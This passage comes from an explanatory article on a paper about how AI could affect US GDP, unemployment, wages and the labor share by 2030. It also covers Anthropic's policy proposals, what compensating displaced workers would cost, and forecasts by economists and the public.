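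Rigidity matters much less when AI displaces fewer people. In the substantial scenario, raising rigidity from 0.5 to 0.9 increases overall unemployment only from 4.6 to 5.2 percent.

### How high is 11.9 percent?

"Mass unemployment", the phrase in the Euronews headline, is a fair description of an annual average unemployment rate of 11.9 percent, which would be the highest in the United States since 1940. It is nearly three times the 4.2 percent that Fortune (2026) reported for June 2026, and above the monthly peak of 10.8 percent in late 1982. It is about half the rate in 1933, the worst year of the Great Depression, when roughly a quarter of the labor force had no job.

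The substantial scenario does not produce mass unemployment. Its unemployment rate is 4.6 percent, below the average since the Second World War. About 2.5 percent of all workers lose their place in cognitive work and have to move to other occupations. Anthropic shows 1.8 percent having done so by 2030, which leaves 0.7 percent. In the extreme scenario, more than five times as many people have to move, and fewer than half of them succeed.

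Sales are already rising in the extreme scenario, so an economic recovery wouldn't bring back the engineer's old job. Unemployment is at 11.9 percent and still climbing when the scenario ends.

### What the frictions cost

If workers could move between the two groups instantly, GDP in the extreme scenario would be about 44 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32.4 percent, a difference of about $3.9 trillion a year at 2025 prices. The 44 percent figure, which the paper doesn't report, comes from putting the scenario's values into the paper's Proposition 1 and adding the small effect of faster research. Proposition 1 describes an economy where workers move freely and everyone earns the same wage.

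If workers could move freely between occupations, cognitive employment would fall by about 23 percent, slightly more than in the published scenario. But everyone who left would have another job, unemployment would stay at 3.8 percent, and pay in all occupations would be about 7 percent higher than without AI. Under the paper's main assumptions, then, automation causes mass unemployment and falling pay only because workers have difficulty changing occupations. If investors supplied much less additional capital, however, average pay could be lower than without AI even if workers could move freely.

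Most of the lost output comes from people working in the wrong occupations. With fully flexible pay, almost everyone has a job, but GDP is only 36.6 percent above the no-AI path because too many people remain in cognitive work while construction companies can't find staff. This mismatch accounts for more than 7 of the nearly 12 percentage points of lost output. Slow pay adjustment, which leaves many of these cognitive workers without jobs, accounts for the other 4.

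Even a perfect retraining program might not recover all of this, because an economy with free movement would also need a capital stock about 68 percent larger than without AI. The published scenario's figure of 56 percent is already hard to believe.

### Would exposed occupations really shrink?

Some of the paper's reviewers doubted that AI would cause mass unemployment. Chandar writes in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that technology takes over some tasks but can also increase the demand for human work, and that the second effect has historically been larger. Telephone operators and assembly line workers lost jobs, but new jobs appeared for content moderators and rideshare drivers. Work as a whole survived, which the model also predicts in the long run. This history is weaker evidence that the exposed occupations will recover, since telephone operators did not.

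According to Fortune, Amodei said in May 2026 that companies can use AI to do the same work with fewer people, which leads to layoffs, or to do more with the people they have, which "requires creativity". An insurer whose engineers become twice as productive, for example, could dismiss half of them or keep them all and replace its thirty-year-old claims system.

In the model, demand never grows enough for firms to keep all their workers. Firms do only somewhat more of a task when it gets cheaper, so they use about half of any time saved to do more of the same work and the other half to cut staff. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment would have to shrink by almost 7 percent even if AI only assisted workers and didn't automate any tasks.

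That result depends on the elasticity of substitution of 0.5, for which the evidence is limited. If the elasticity were 2 and AI automated half of the work it performs instead of 90 percent, cognitive employment would rise by about 2 percent under the paper's equations, with everything else about AI as in the extreme scenario. The reviewers' doubts are therefore compatible with very capable and widely used AI.

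They are much harder to reconcile with the scenario's assumptions of 90 percent automation and no new tasks. Under those assumptions, cognitive employment would fall by about 18 percent even with an elasticity of 2. The expectation of more jobs for engineers therefore conflicts mainly with the scenario's assumption about how much work AI will do alone.

### People who stop looking

In the model, the engineer cannot give up looking for work, retire early or return to college. Everyone who loses a job keeps looking for another and so counts as unemployed. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that much of the adjustment between occupations has historically come from people entering and leaving the labor force.

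In Levy Yeyati's model, AI eventually automates 35 percent of labor tasks, however fast firms adopt it. Displaced workers wait for retraining, and some leave the labor force for good, for instance by retiring or going on a disability pension. The share who leave is 8 percent when adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, and 26 percent when it takes 4.4 years, because faster adoption makes the queue for retraining longer and waiting less worthwhile.

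AI use in the extreme scenario spreads fast enough to cover the same range in about six years, much closer to the faster case. The 8 percent is based on survey data, but nobody has measured how many people the country can retrain in a year, and the results depend heavily on that number. With half the assumed retraining capacity, 24 percent of displaced workers leave even under slow adoption, and 45 percent leave under fast adoption.

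The unemployment rate understates the damage when people stop looking for work, because it no longer counts them. If a quarter of the extreme scenario's unemployed cognitive workers stopped looking, the overall rate would fall from 11.9 to about 9.5 percent without anyone finding work. That is close to the peak after the 2008 financial crisis, so the scenario would no longer look unprecedented. The share of adults with a job would be a better measure.

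In the model, young people enter the two groups in proportion to the groups' current sizes, so most still go into cognitive work in 2029 even as electricians' pay rises sharply. In reality, many school leavers would notice the difference in pay, and their choices could reduce unemployment. The model also prevents employed cognitive workers from changing occupation without first becoming unemployed. Both restrictions make unemployment in the model too high, though three and a half years is a short time for career choices to change the workforce much.

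### Falling demand and recessions

An unemployed engineer spends less, which can cost other people their jobs. The model leaves this out.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes why firms might keep replacing workers even if they foresaw the consequences. If a firm replaces a worker who earns $100,000 with AI that costs $30,000, it saves $70,000 before switching costs. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the worker replaces 30 percent of the lost pay with other income and would have spent half of the remaining $70,000 on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses $35,000 in sales, but if it has 100 equal firms, the one that made the cut loses only $350 of that.

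Every firm faces the same incentive, so with these numbers firms in a highly competitive industry automate twice as much as would maximize their combined profits. A monopolist would automate less because it would bear the whole loss.

The main version of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model exaggerates the danger because it assumes that firm owners spend none of their additional profit in the industry. When the researchers relax this assumption, the problem becomes smaller but doesn't disappear. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is about the same as without AI, so consumer spending needn't collapse. But the economy produces a third more, and someone has to buy the additional output. If the owners of capital don't spend or invest enough, firms will lay off more people than the scenario's model predicts, including in the occupations where the engineer is supposed to find work.

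The model doesn't include ordinary recessions or financial crises. The downturn after 2008 raised the annual unemployment rate by about five points, and a crash in AI investment could have a similar effect. But a crash might also slow the spread of AI, which would reduce the job losses AI causes. For a given amount of AI, the 11.9 percent unemployment figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because the model leaves out weak demand.

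### What happens to the engineer

Anthropic acknowledges that the model "does not follow individual workers". It computes how many people are unemployed each month, but not how old they are or how long they have been out of work. A cognitive unemployment rate of 17.9 percent could mean that many people lose a few months' income or that a smaller number lose several years' income. The low chance of finding a job suggests long spells of unemployment.

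The model also greatly overstates how well workers do after changing occupation. All workers earn the same before AI. Anyone who changes occupation immediately receives the full pay of the new one, and by 2030 pay outside cognitive work is 33.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. In that year, an engineer who becomes an electrician earns about 50 percent more than the engineers who kept their jobs, without an apprenticeship or a period on a trainee's wage.

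In practice, displaced workers usually earn less in their new jobs. Korinek and colleagues cite losses of 10 to 20 percent among those who find new work, concentrated among people who change occupation. Levy Yeyati uses survey data from January 2024, in which workers aged 20 to 34 earned about 95 percent of their old pay in their new jobs, those aged 35 to 54 earned about 92 percent, and those aged 55 to 67 earned 74 percent. Strong demand for electricians could reduce these losses in the extreme scenario, but a 55-year-old engineer starting a trade would still be competing with people who have thirty years of experience in it.

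## Who gains and who loses

In the extreme scenario, the economy produces almost a third more in 2030 than it would without AI, but workers as a whole earn about the same. The labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent, and 45 percent of an economy 1.32 times as large is about 60 percent of what output would be without AI. The owners of capital receive the whole increase. Workers in cognitive occupations lose about as much as other workers gain.

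In the table, GDP on the no-AI path is 100, so one point is about $335 billion a year at 2025 prices. The figures combine the percentages Korinek and colleagues report with the two groups' shares of employment.

| Income at the start of 2030 | No-AI path | Extreme | Change, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in cognitive occupations | 37.4 | 25.8 | −31 |
| Workers in other occupations | 22.6 | 34.0 | about +50 |
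| Owners of capital | 40.0 | 72.6 | +81 |
| GDP | 100 | 132.4 | +32 |

Cognitive workers who keep their jobs earn 11.5 percent less than they would without AI, and about 6 percent less than in mid-2026. More than two thirds of the group's loss comes from there being far fewer cognitive jobs.

In the scenario, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than on the no-AI path. But this average covers only people with jobs, and about 8 percent fewer people have one, so total wage income is almost the same on both paths.

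Capital income rises 81 percent, but investors have to put up 56 percent more capital to get it. The annual return on each dollar rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. Many office workers own some capital, but seldom enough to make up for lower pay. An engineer with a $150,000 salary and $200,000 in a retirement fund would gain $3,600 a year from the higher return and lose about $17,000 in pay.

### Why electricians gain

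Pay outside cognitive work rises by 33.6 percent relative to the no-AI path. In the model, AI can't do physical work such as installing wiring, and a larger economy needs more of it. If electricians' pay didn't change, employers would want almost a third more of their work. But so few office workers manage to switch to such jobs that employment outside cognitive work rises by only about 14 percent. Pay therefore rises until demand matches the number of workers available. The rise is large because customers cut their orders by only about half a percent for each 1 percent rise in price.

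Most of this gain exists because engineers can't easily become electricians. If workers could switch occupations freely, electricians' pay would be only about 7 percent above the no-AI path, compared with 70 percent if cognitive pay were fully flexible, which would keep almost everyone in cognitive work. A successful retraining program would therefore help engineers partly at the expense of existing electricians.

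I would trust this result more for electricians than for the rest of the group.

The model gives cooks and cleaners the same 33.6 percent rise, although laid-off office workers would eat out less and empty offices would need less cleaning.

### Why a task's whole wage bill moves to capital

Suppose an insurer pays a claims handler $60,000 a year and AI can do the same work for $57,000. The insurer saves $3,000, but the handler loses $60,000, and $57,000 now goes to the owners of the computers and software. If AI did the work for $27,000, which is roughly the size of saving in the extreme scenario, the handler would still lose $60,000. But the economy would be $33,000 better off instead of $3,000, and customers would receive much of that gain through lower prices as insurers competed.

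Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first case "so-so automation". The technology is just good enough to replace the worker, so it redistributes a lot of income but creates little new income.

The same logic explains the fall in the labor share. In the extreme scenario, the tasks that AI takes over initially account for 16 percent of all spending (27 percent of tasks × labor's 60 percent share). If AI did them at almost the old cost, the capital share would rise from 40 to about 56 percent. But because AI more than halves the cost and firms don't buy twice as much, spending on these tasks shrinks to about 11 percent. That alone would put the capital share at 51 percent, but capital also becomes more expensive, which raises the share to 55 percent.

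Even in the substantial scenario, labor's share of income falls by four percentage points in four years, which Korinek and colleagues describe as only slightly less than the American decline over the four decades after 1980.

### When capital is scarce

AI's productivity gains are split between wages and the rental price of capital. At the starting income shares, each 1 percent rise in that rental price takes about two thirds of a percent off wages. If investors readily supply more computers, vans and buildings, the price hardly rises and workers keep most of the gain. Otherwise, employers compete for scarce equipment and the gain goes to its owners.

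The outcome depends on the capital supply elasticity (ε), which measures how strongly investment responds to higher returns. The first two rows of the table are the paper's results for the extreme scenario, and the last two follow from its figures for GDP and the labor share.

| Extreme scenario, start of 2030 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 6 | ε = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage, percent relative to the no-AI path | −9.2 | +9.7 | +18.3 | +30.1 |
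| Labor share, percent of income | 41.2 | 45.2 | 46.9 | 49.1 |
| Total labor income, percent relative to the no-AI path | −17 | 0 | +7 | +17 |
| Total capital income, percent relative to the no-AI path | +78 | +81 | +82 | +82 |

Capital income hardly varies with the assumed elasticity of capital supply. With an elasticity of 1 instead of 3, investors supply much less additional capital but earn a much higher return on it, so they collect about the same amount. Nearly all the variation is in labor income. The finding that total labor income stays flat therefore depends on assuming an elasticity of 3, since other values make that income fall or rise by a sixth.

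Even an elasticity of 1 requires far more building than the United States is on course for, so the column in which average pay falls deserves at least as much attention as the published one.

Workers do better in the long run under the paper's theory, though that does little to help someone who loses a job in 2029. Investors can always build more machines, so the return on capital eventually goes back to normal and the productivity gain goes to wages.

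### What compensation would cost

Cognitive workers lose income equal to 11.6 percent of baseline GDP, or about $3.9 trillion a year. GDP rises by 32.4 percent, almost three times that loss. Replacing the lost income would take about 9 percent of the larger GDP (11.6 ÷ 132.4), which Korinek and colleagues compare to the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

According to the paper, this transfer would leave the rest of the economy "more than 20 percent ahead", but the gain works out to about 52 percent. With cognitive workers back at 37.4, everyone else has 132.4 − 37.4 = 95.0, compared with 62.6 without AI. The paper's figure seems to come from subtracting the transfer from the total gain (32.4 − 11.6 = 20.8). But the 32.4 is already net of what cognitive workers lost, so this subtraction counts the loss twice.

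If the owners of capital paid for the whole transfer, they would still have 61 points instead of 40. Their percentage gain would be about the same as that of workers outside cognitive occupations.

The 9 percent also measures the loss to occupations, not to the people in them, so compensating those people could cost less. An engineer who becomes an electrician drops out of the cognitive wage bill but still has an income. By the paper's numbers, people who switch this way earn roughly 4 points in their new jobs, which would cut the loss to just under 8 points, or 6 percent of GDP. That relies on the paper's generous assumption that they get an experienced electrician's pay from the first day.

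A tax on all capital income that raised 11.6 points would cut investors' annual return by about 2.1 percentage points, to 6.2 percent. In the model, investors supply additional capital only if they earn more than the 6.5 percent they would get without AI. The tax would therefore discourage much of the investment that was supposed to generate the revenue. A consumption tax would discourage investment less, but displaced workers would pay it too.

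The paper's scenario relies on foreign investors for part of the additional capital, so some of the gains would go abroad. If foreigners financed all of that capital, its return and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment would absorb about 26 of the 32.4 points, leaving Americans as a group only about 6 points better off. Americans could still compensate cognitive workers, but this would take about two thirds of the American winners' gains unless the government taxed the foreign owners.

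Compensation would cost much less in the substantial scenario, about 1.6 percent of GDP, or a fifth of the GDP gain. But a footnote in the paper describes a worse variant, in which AI is as capable, as widely used and as productive per task as in the substantial scenario, but automates 90 percent of what it does, creates no new tasks and leaves displaced workers with the extreme scenario's poor chances of switching. The variant's capital supply elasticity is 1. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, while total labor income falls by 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the GDP gain, compared with 36 percent in the extreme scenario.

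Korinek and colleagues overstate the case when they present this as so-so technology, in which compensation would "consume most of the gains". AI still cuts the cost of each task by 36 percent, and after the transfer everyone else would be about 11 percent better off than without AI, because the GDP gain is again net of the loss. The transfer would take a little under half of the winners' gains, which is still much harder to ask of them than the roughly one quarter it would take in the extreme scenario.

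The paper warns that no past technological change has led to transfers on this scale. It cites the American regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports as evidence that compensation "mostly does not happen on its own". Shoppers across the country benefited from cheaper goods, but the towns that lost factories mostly bore the losses themselves.

### What Anthropic proposes

Anthropic (2026) set out its proposals for each level of unemployment in its Economic Policy Framework, three months before the scenarios came out.

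| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, easier occupational licensing, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, aid for the worst-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, possibly including a basic income, and new taxes to pay for it |

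The investment accounts would extend those that the federal government already seeds for newborns. Young adults and workers in exposed occupations would join first, and the accounts could hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic concedes that the accounts grow too slowly to cushion job losses soon. To pay out the extreme scenario's $3.9 trillion a year at an 8.3 percent return, they would need about $47 trillion, or a quarter of all the capital in the country.

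Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse one. Anthropic cites American evidence that this insurance gets people back to work and pays for itself, but also less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. Licensing reform addresses the extreme scenario's main bottleneck more directly, since about 24 percent of American workers hold a license or certification. It would also reduce the scarcity that raises electricians' pay, so electricians may well oppose it.

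At around 10 percent unemployment, Anthropic would also support rules and incentives to make firms displace workers more slowly. It insists that these apply to every firm, because a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to the others. That condition is convenient for Anthropic, but it is also sound economics, for the reason Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give in their layoff model.

The plan reserves lasting redistribution for its highest level, when unemployment is "above historical peaks". The extreme scenario's 11.9 percent unemployment would be a postwar record but not an all-time one, so whether it reaches that level depends on how far back one looks.

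If pay is fully flexible, pay for cognitive work falls by 42 percent in the extreme scenario without raising unemployment, so the plan's main trigger would never go off. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, labor force participation and the labor share. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, suggests that hiring and participation would be better measures than unemployment, because firms may stop recruiting long before they lay anyone off.

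### Who would pay

Clark's advice to policymakers to "get ready to spend" assumes that fast growth would bring in money, but under today's taxes it would bring in less than the growth figure suggests. According to Anthropic's framework, the United States taxes labor much more heavily than capital, and in the extreme scenario all the additional income goes to capital. If the government took 25 percent of labor income and 15 percent of capital income, its revenue would rise by about 5 points, less than half of what compensation would cost. Clark also told NPR, in the report Michigan Public carried, that he expects AI to enter the economy "more slowly" than its capabilities improve, which makes the extreme scenario's windfall less likely.

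Dario Amodei has suggested funding a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI* (Huamani, 2026). Taxing AI companies alone wouldn't raise enough. With the 3 percent tax on revenue he suggested in 2025, they would need sales of about three times GDP to fund the extreme scenario's transfer. In its framework, Anthropic lists broader options, including consumption taxes and levies on computing power, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the highest level of disruption.

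Anthropic has committed $200 million to research on such policies. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the money would fund perhaps ten to thirty projects. These could include long-running trials of a basic income, guaranteed jobs for displaced workers, and a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands its best retraining programs to see whether they still work at scale. According to the agenda, nobody has good evidence on who would ultimately bear the cost of taxes on AI. Large trials often take years, though, and the extreme scenario leaves little more than three years to run them.

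Other AI companies have made similar promises. In April, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, taxes on automated labor and a four-day week, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). The article also reports that the industry's leaders know how dangerous the politics of extreme wealth could become for them.

Critics doubt that a company should design the remedies for its own product's effects. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organization, told Gamboa (2026) for *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*. DeVaan wants governments to regulate AI companies more strictly and do their own research on AI's benefits and harms. The coaches belong to a separate $150 million fellowship program. The Next Web points out that they train on Claude, so the nonprofits they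 help may end up dependent on Anthropic's product. Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact* reports an older complaint that the company uses safety and regulation to consolidate its power and raise its valuation.

Anthropic's self-interest doesn't make its proposals wrong. Longer unemployment benefits and better retraining are ordinary ideas that many economists with no stake in AI support, and a company trying only to reassure the public would be unlikely to publish a scenario with 11.9 percent unemployment. But the framework is most specific about measures that taxpayers would fund and vaguest about what AI companies would pay. It says Anthropic is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" without naming an amount. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but they would decide who benefits.

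Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, and its framework suggests putting shares in AI companies into Americans' investment accounts. If the government bought Anthropic's shares for those accounts, the purchases would support the stock's price, whereas if Anthropic donated them, its owners would bear the cost. Windfall Trust argues that sharing equity with the public at the listing would help show whether the framework is a "credible commitment or cheap talk", and notes that Anthropic hasn't promised to do so.

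## What other economists and the public expect

Most economists expect much less growth and unemployment by 2030 than in the extreme scenario, even when they assume very capable AI. The American public's expectations for GDP and unemployment are less clear, because Anthropic inferred them from answers to other questions.

### Published estimates

Korinek and colleagues designed their scenarios to cover roughly the range of published predictions. They compare the modest scenario with estimates by Acemoglu and by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They place the substantial scenario near 2023 forecasts by banks and consultancies, such as Goldman Sachs. They also place it near later work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel and by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group. For the extreme scenario, they point to an earlier model of Korinek's and other studies of artificial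 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues summarize most of these estimates in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

| Estimate | Effect of AI | Period | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP growth 0.07 points a year higher | Ten years | Most tasks within AI's reach have little value or are hard to automate reliably |
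| Penn Wharton | GDP 1.5 percent higher in total | To 2035 | The boost to growth eventually fades to under 0.04 points a year |
| OECD | TFP growth 0.25 to 0.6 points a year higher | Ten years | Industries that use little AI hold back the rest |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP growth 0.5 to 1.3 points a year higher | Ten years | Firms can profitably automate many more tasks than Acemoglu assumes |
| Goldman Sachs | Labor productivity growth about 1.5 points a year higher | Ten years | Firms adopt AI widely |
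| Korinek's AGI model | Productivity growth above 18 percent a year | After AGI arrives | AI can replace human labor |

The scenarios' gains come faster than those in the estimates they resemble. In the modest scenario, TFP is 0.7 percent above the no-AI path by January 2030, about what Acemoglu's rate would add up to in ten years. The substantial scenario's GDP gain is 8.3 percent, nearly all of it within three and a half years. At Goldman Sachs's rate, that gain would take more than five years. Penn Wharton's estimate of a 1.5 percent gain by 2035 is smaller and later than the modest scenario's 1.6 percent, so it doesn't belong in the substantial group.

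Several of these estimates describe old AI, which is a good reason to expect faster growth than they predict. Aghion and Bunel started from ratings of what GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could do with some extra software. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes most of the spread in published estimates to whether the researchers expect AGI. AI researchers generally expect it, but few economists do.

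But economists disagree widely even when they don't assume AGI. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Aghion and Bunel used the same formula for total factor productivity as Acemoglu but got very different results because they put different numbers into it. Aghion and Bunel's highest figure is almost 19 times Acemoglu's.

The AGI studies support large effects, but seldom by 2030. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose review Karger and colleagues cite, estimate about a 50 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can replace most human labor arrives. In a survey published in 2024, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for AI outperforming people at every task. The extreme scenario assumes much less capable AI, which does no physical work, but assumes it arrives much sooner.

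### The odds according to economists

Karger and colleagues also ran the most detailed recent survey on the question. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 people with a record of unusually accurate forecasting, and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of about eight hours on the survey.

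The researchers described three levels of capability that AI might reach by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. They also forecast growth and unemployment, both overall and assuming each level of progress.

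The growth forecasts are averages for the five years from 2025 to 2029, so they can't be compared with the extreme scenario's 15.4 percent, which is for one year. The table converts the three scenarios to the same five-year average, using the GDP levels in the September paper.

| | GDP growth, average for 2025–29, percent a year | Unemployment in 2030, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' median forecast | 2.5 | 5 |
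| Economists' median, assuming rapid AI progress | 3.3 | 6 |
| Modest scenario | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Substantial scenario | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Extreme scenario | 7.6 | 11.9 |

Economists' overall growth forecast is slightly above the modest scenario. Rapid progress would bring more capable AI than the extreme scenario does, because it includes robots, yet the median economist expects less growth from it than in the substantial scenario. Timing explains part of this, since the AI might not arrive until the end of 2030, after the five years are over. But timing can't be the main reason, because the same economists expect growth of only 3.5 percent a year in 2045–49. AI experts expect 5.3 percent for those years.

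The survey allows a rough estimate of the extreme scenario's odds. If AI progress is rapid, the economists' combined forecasts imply a 10 percent chance that growth averages more than 6.4 percent over the five years. Multiplying that by the 14 percent chance of rapid progress gives a 1.4 percent chance of both. The extreme scenario's 7.6 percent growth is even less likely. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because economists who think rapid progress is likely may also expect more growth from it. AI experts consider very fast growth much more likely, and their combined forecasts imply at least a 10 percent chance that growth averages 10 percent or more if progress is rapid.

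The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, describes the reasons economists gave for expecting so little from such capable AI. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and power plants, chips and data centers take years to build. Some economists also pointed out that no developed country has ever sustained double-digit growth. In the terms of Anthropic's model, these are mostly doubts about the diffusion share and the supply of capital.

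Tom Cunningham, an economist who read a draft of Anthropic's paper, has argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this and found that differing views of what capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the variation in long-run forecasts than differing odds on AI progress did. Economists who read the same description may still have imagined different AI systems, so some of the disagreement counted as economic may have been about AI. Even so, the result suggests that people won't come to agree just because AI models improve.

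The economists' forecasts are closer to the extreme scenario on employment than on unemployment, because they expect AI to push people out of the labor force, which can't happen in Anthropic's model. With rapid progress, the median economist expects about 59 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2030, compared with 61.5 percent if progress is slow. Combined with the difference in unemployment, that means almost 5 percent fewer people would have jobs with rapid progress than with slow progress. In the extreme scenario, about 8 percent fewer people have jobs than on the no-AI path.

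The survey's weakness is its sample. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent finished. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the economists "leading", but only two came from the survey's group of well-known economists, and 63 percent had never published in any of the field's top five journals. Weighting the answers to correct for participants' lower experience and the many Europeans among them barely changed the results. The survey also closed in February, so its odds on AI progress predate most of what happened in 2026.

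Company executives expect even less, at least from their own firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, the executives predicted that over three years AI would raise their firm's productivity by 1.4 percent and its output by 0.8 percent, and cut its employment by 0.7 percent. These figures are close to the modest scenario. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. Neither group's predictions cover firms that don't exist yet, or rivals that AI might drive out of business.

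Still, hundreds of economists signed an open letter in July 2026 saying that institutions "must act now", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it too. The letter warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". An economist could sign it and still give the extreme scenario a 1 percent chance, because the letter covers ten years and describes only a possibility.

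### How Anthropic surveyed the public

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for Anthropic from 11 to 23 August 2026 and weighted the answers to match the adult population. The questions covered the same five points as the explorer. On the first point, respondents estimated when AI will match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a discovery worth a Nobel Prize.

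Korinek and colleagues turned each person's answers into the model's numbers. The table shows how this works for an invented respondent.

| Question | Answer | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do by 2030 | Six of the eight tasks | 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.624 | m = 0.44 |
| How much people will use it | For 25 to 49 percent of what it can do | Middle of the range | d = 0.37 |
| Whether AI works alone | One task alone, two with workers checking, one mainly by workers with AI's help, one without AI | (1 + ½ + ½ + 0) ÷ 4 | ψ = 0.50 |
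| Time a task takes with AI | About half | ln(1 ÷ 0.5) | a = 0.69 |
| Time to find a job in a new occupation | 7 to 12 months | 0.17 × 3 ÷ 9.5 | μ = 0.05 |

The 0.95 allows for in-person work, and the 0.624 is the cognitive occupations' share of employment. The three months in the last row is the length of a normal job search. With these values, the paper's equations give a GDP about 13 percent above the no-AI path if displaced workers find new jobs immediately, and slightly less if they don't.

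Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered everything they needed.

| Start of 2030 | Median | Middle half of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 8.6 | 3 to 19 |
| GDP growth, percent a year | 5.3 | 3 to 10 |
| Unemployment, all workers, percent | 4.6 | 4 to 6 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers, percent | 4.6 | 3 to 8 |
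| Cognitive employment, percent change since mid-2026 | −4.2 | −9 to −1 |

The medians are very close to the substantial scenario, but the underlying answers differ. The median respondent expects AI to be able to do more than it can in that scenario, but to do only about half of its work alone, rather than three quarters.

On its web page, Anthropic gives a GDP gain of 10 percent and unemployment of around 5 percent for the typical respondent. Rounding alone probably doesn't explain the difference between this GDP gain and the 8.6 percent figure, which is the median of thousands of separate results. Putting the five median answers into the paper's equations gives a gain of about 10 percent.

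Anthropic counts about a tenth of respondents as in line with the extreme scenario, but more respondents expect fast growth than mass unemployment. A quarter of respondents gave answers that imply growth of about 10 percent or more, but for three quarters of them unemployment stays at or below about 6 percent.

### Does the public expect the substantial scenario?

Korinek and colleagues did not ask respondents to forecast any of the outcomes in that table. A person who thinks AI will do six of the eight tasks may never have thought about GDP, or may expect a recession. The survey shows what would follow from people's views about AI if Anthropic's model were right, not that Americans expect 5 percent growth.

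The sample behind these results is also smaller than the headline number of respondents. Morning Consult asked some respondents, chosen at random, about 2027 instead of 2030, and Korinek and colleagues used only the answers about 2030 in the model. If the split was even, about three in five of those asked about 2030 answered all five items. The rest said "not sure" at least once, and people who are unsure about AI may well have different views from the others.

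Some of the similarity to the substantial scenario comes from the method. The survey had no questions about new tasks, how fast employers advertise jobs, how slowly pay adjusts or how much capital investors supply, so Korinek and colleagues used the substantial scenario's values for everyone. Even for someone whose five answers matched the extreme scenario exactly, their calculation would still add one new human task for every four that AI automates. The net loss would be 20 percent of the economy's tasks instead of 27, so unemployment would be lower.

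The list of eight tasks causes a bigger problem. Employed respondents also estimated how much of their own working time they spend on tasks that AI could handle at their level by 2030. For cognitive workers, the median answer was 27 percent, but their answers about the eight tasks imply 71 percent. Korinek and colleagues note that such gaps are common in surveys about new technology, but they use the higher figure.

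With 27 percent, m would be 0.17, slightly below the modest scenario's value, and combining that with the other median answers would give a GDP gain of less than 4 percent instead of about 10 percent. People know what their own jobs involve, though they may underestimate AI or not want to think of themselves as replaceable. The task list has a worse flaw, because it gives a Nobel-level discovery the same weight as all routine emails and documents, which take up far more of the country's working time. The lower figure is probably the better guide to what workers expect, and it would put the public between the modest and substantial scenarios.

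Other parts of the method bias the results in different directions. The question about time savings concerns today's AI, but Korinek and colleagues use the answer for 2030, so the model understates growth for anyone who expects AI to become more useful per task. About 30 percent of respondents said that AI saves no time, even on tasks suited to it. The model's outlook for jobs is worse than the public's. The median respondent thinks a displaced worker will need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, but the model turns this answer into an average wait of at least 20 months.

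In October, Axios and the polling company CivicScience asked more than 7,300 adults directly about the economy in a later poll. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that respondents expected AI to bring growth but not jobs. This resembles the combination in the Euronews headline, but a boom without new jobs is much less severe than 11.9 percent unemployment.

### Anthropic's own staff

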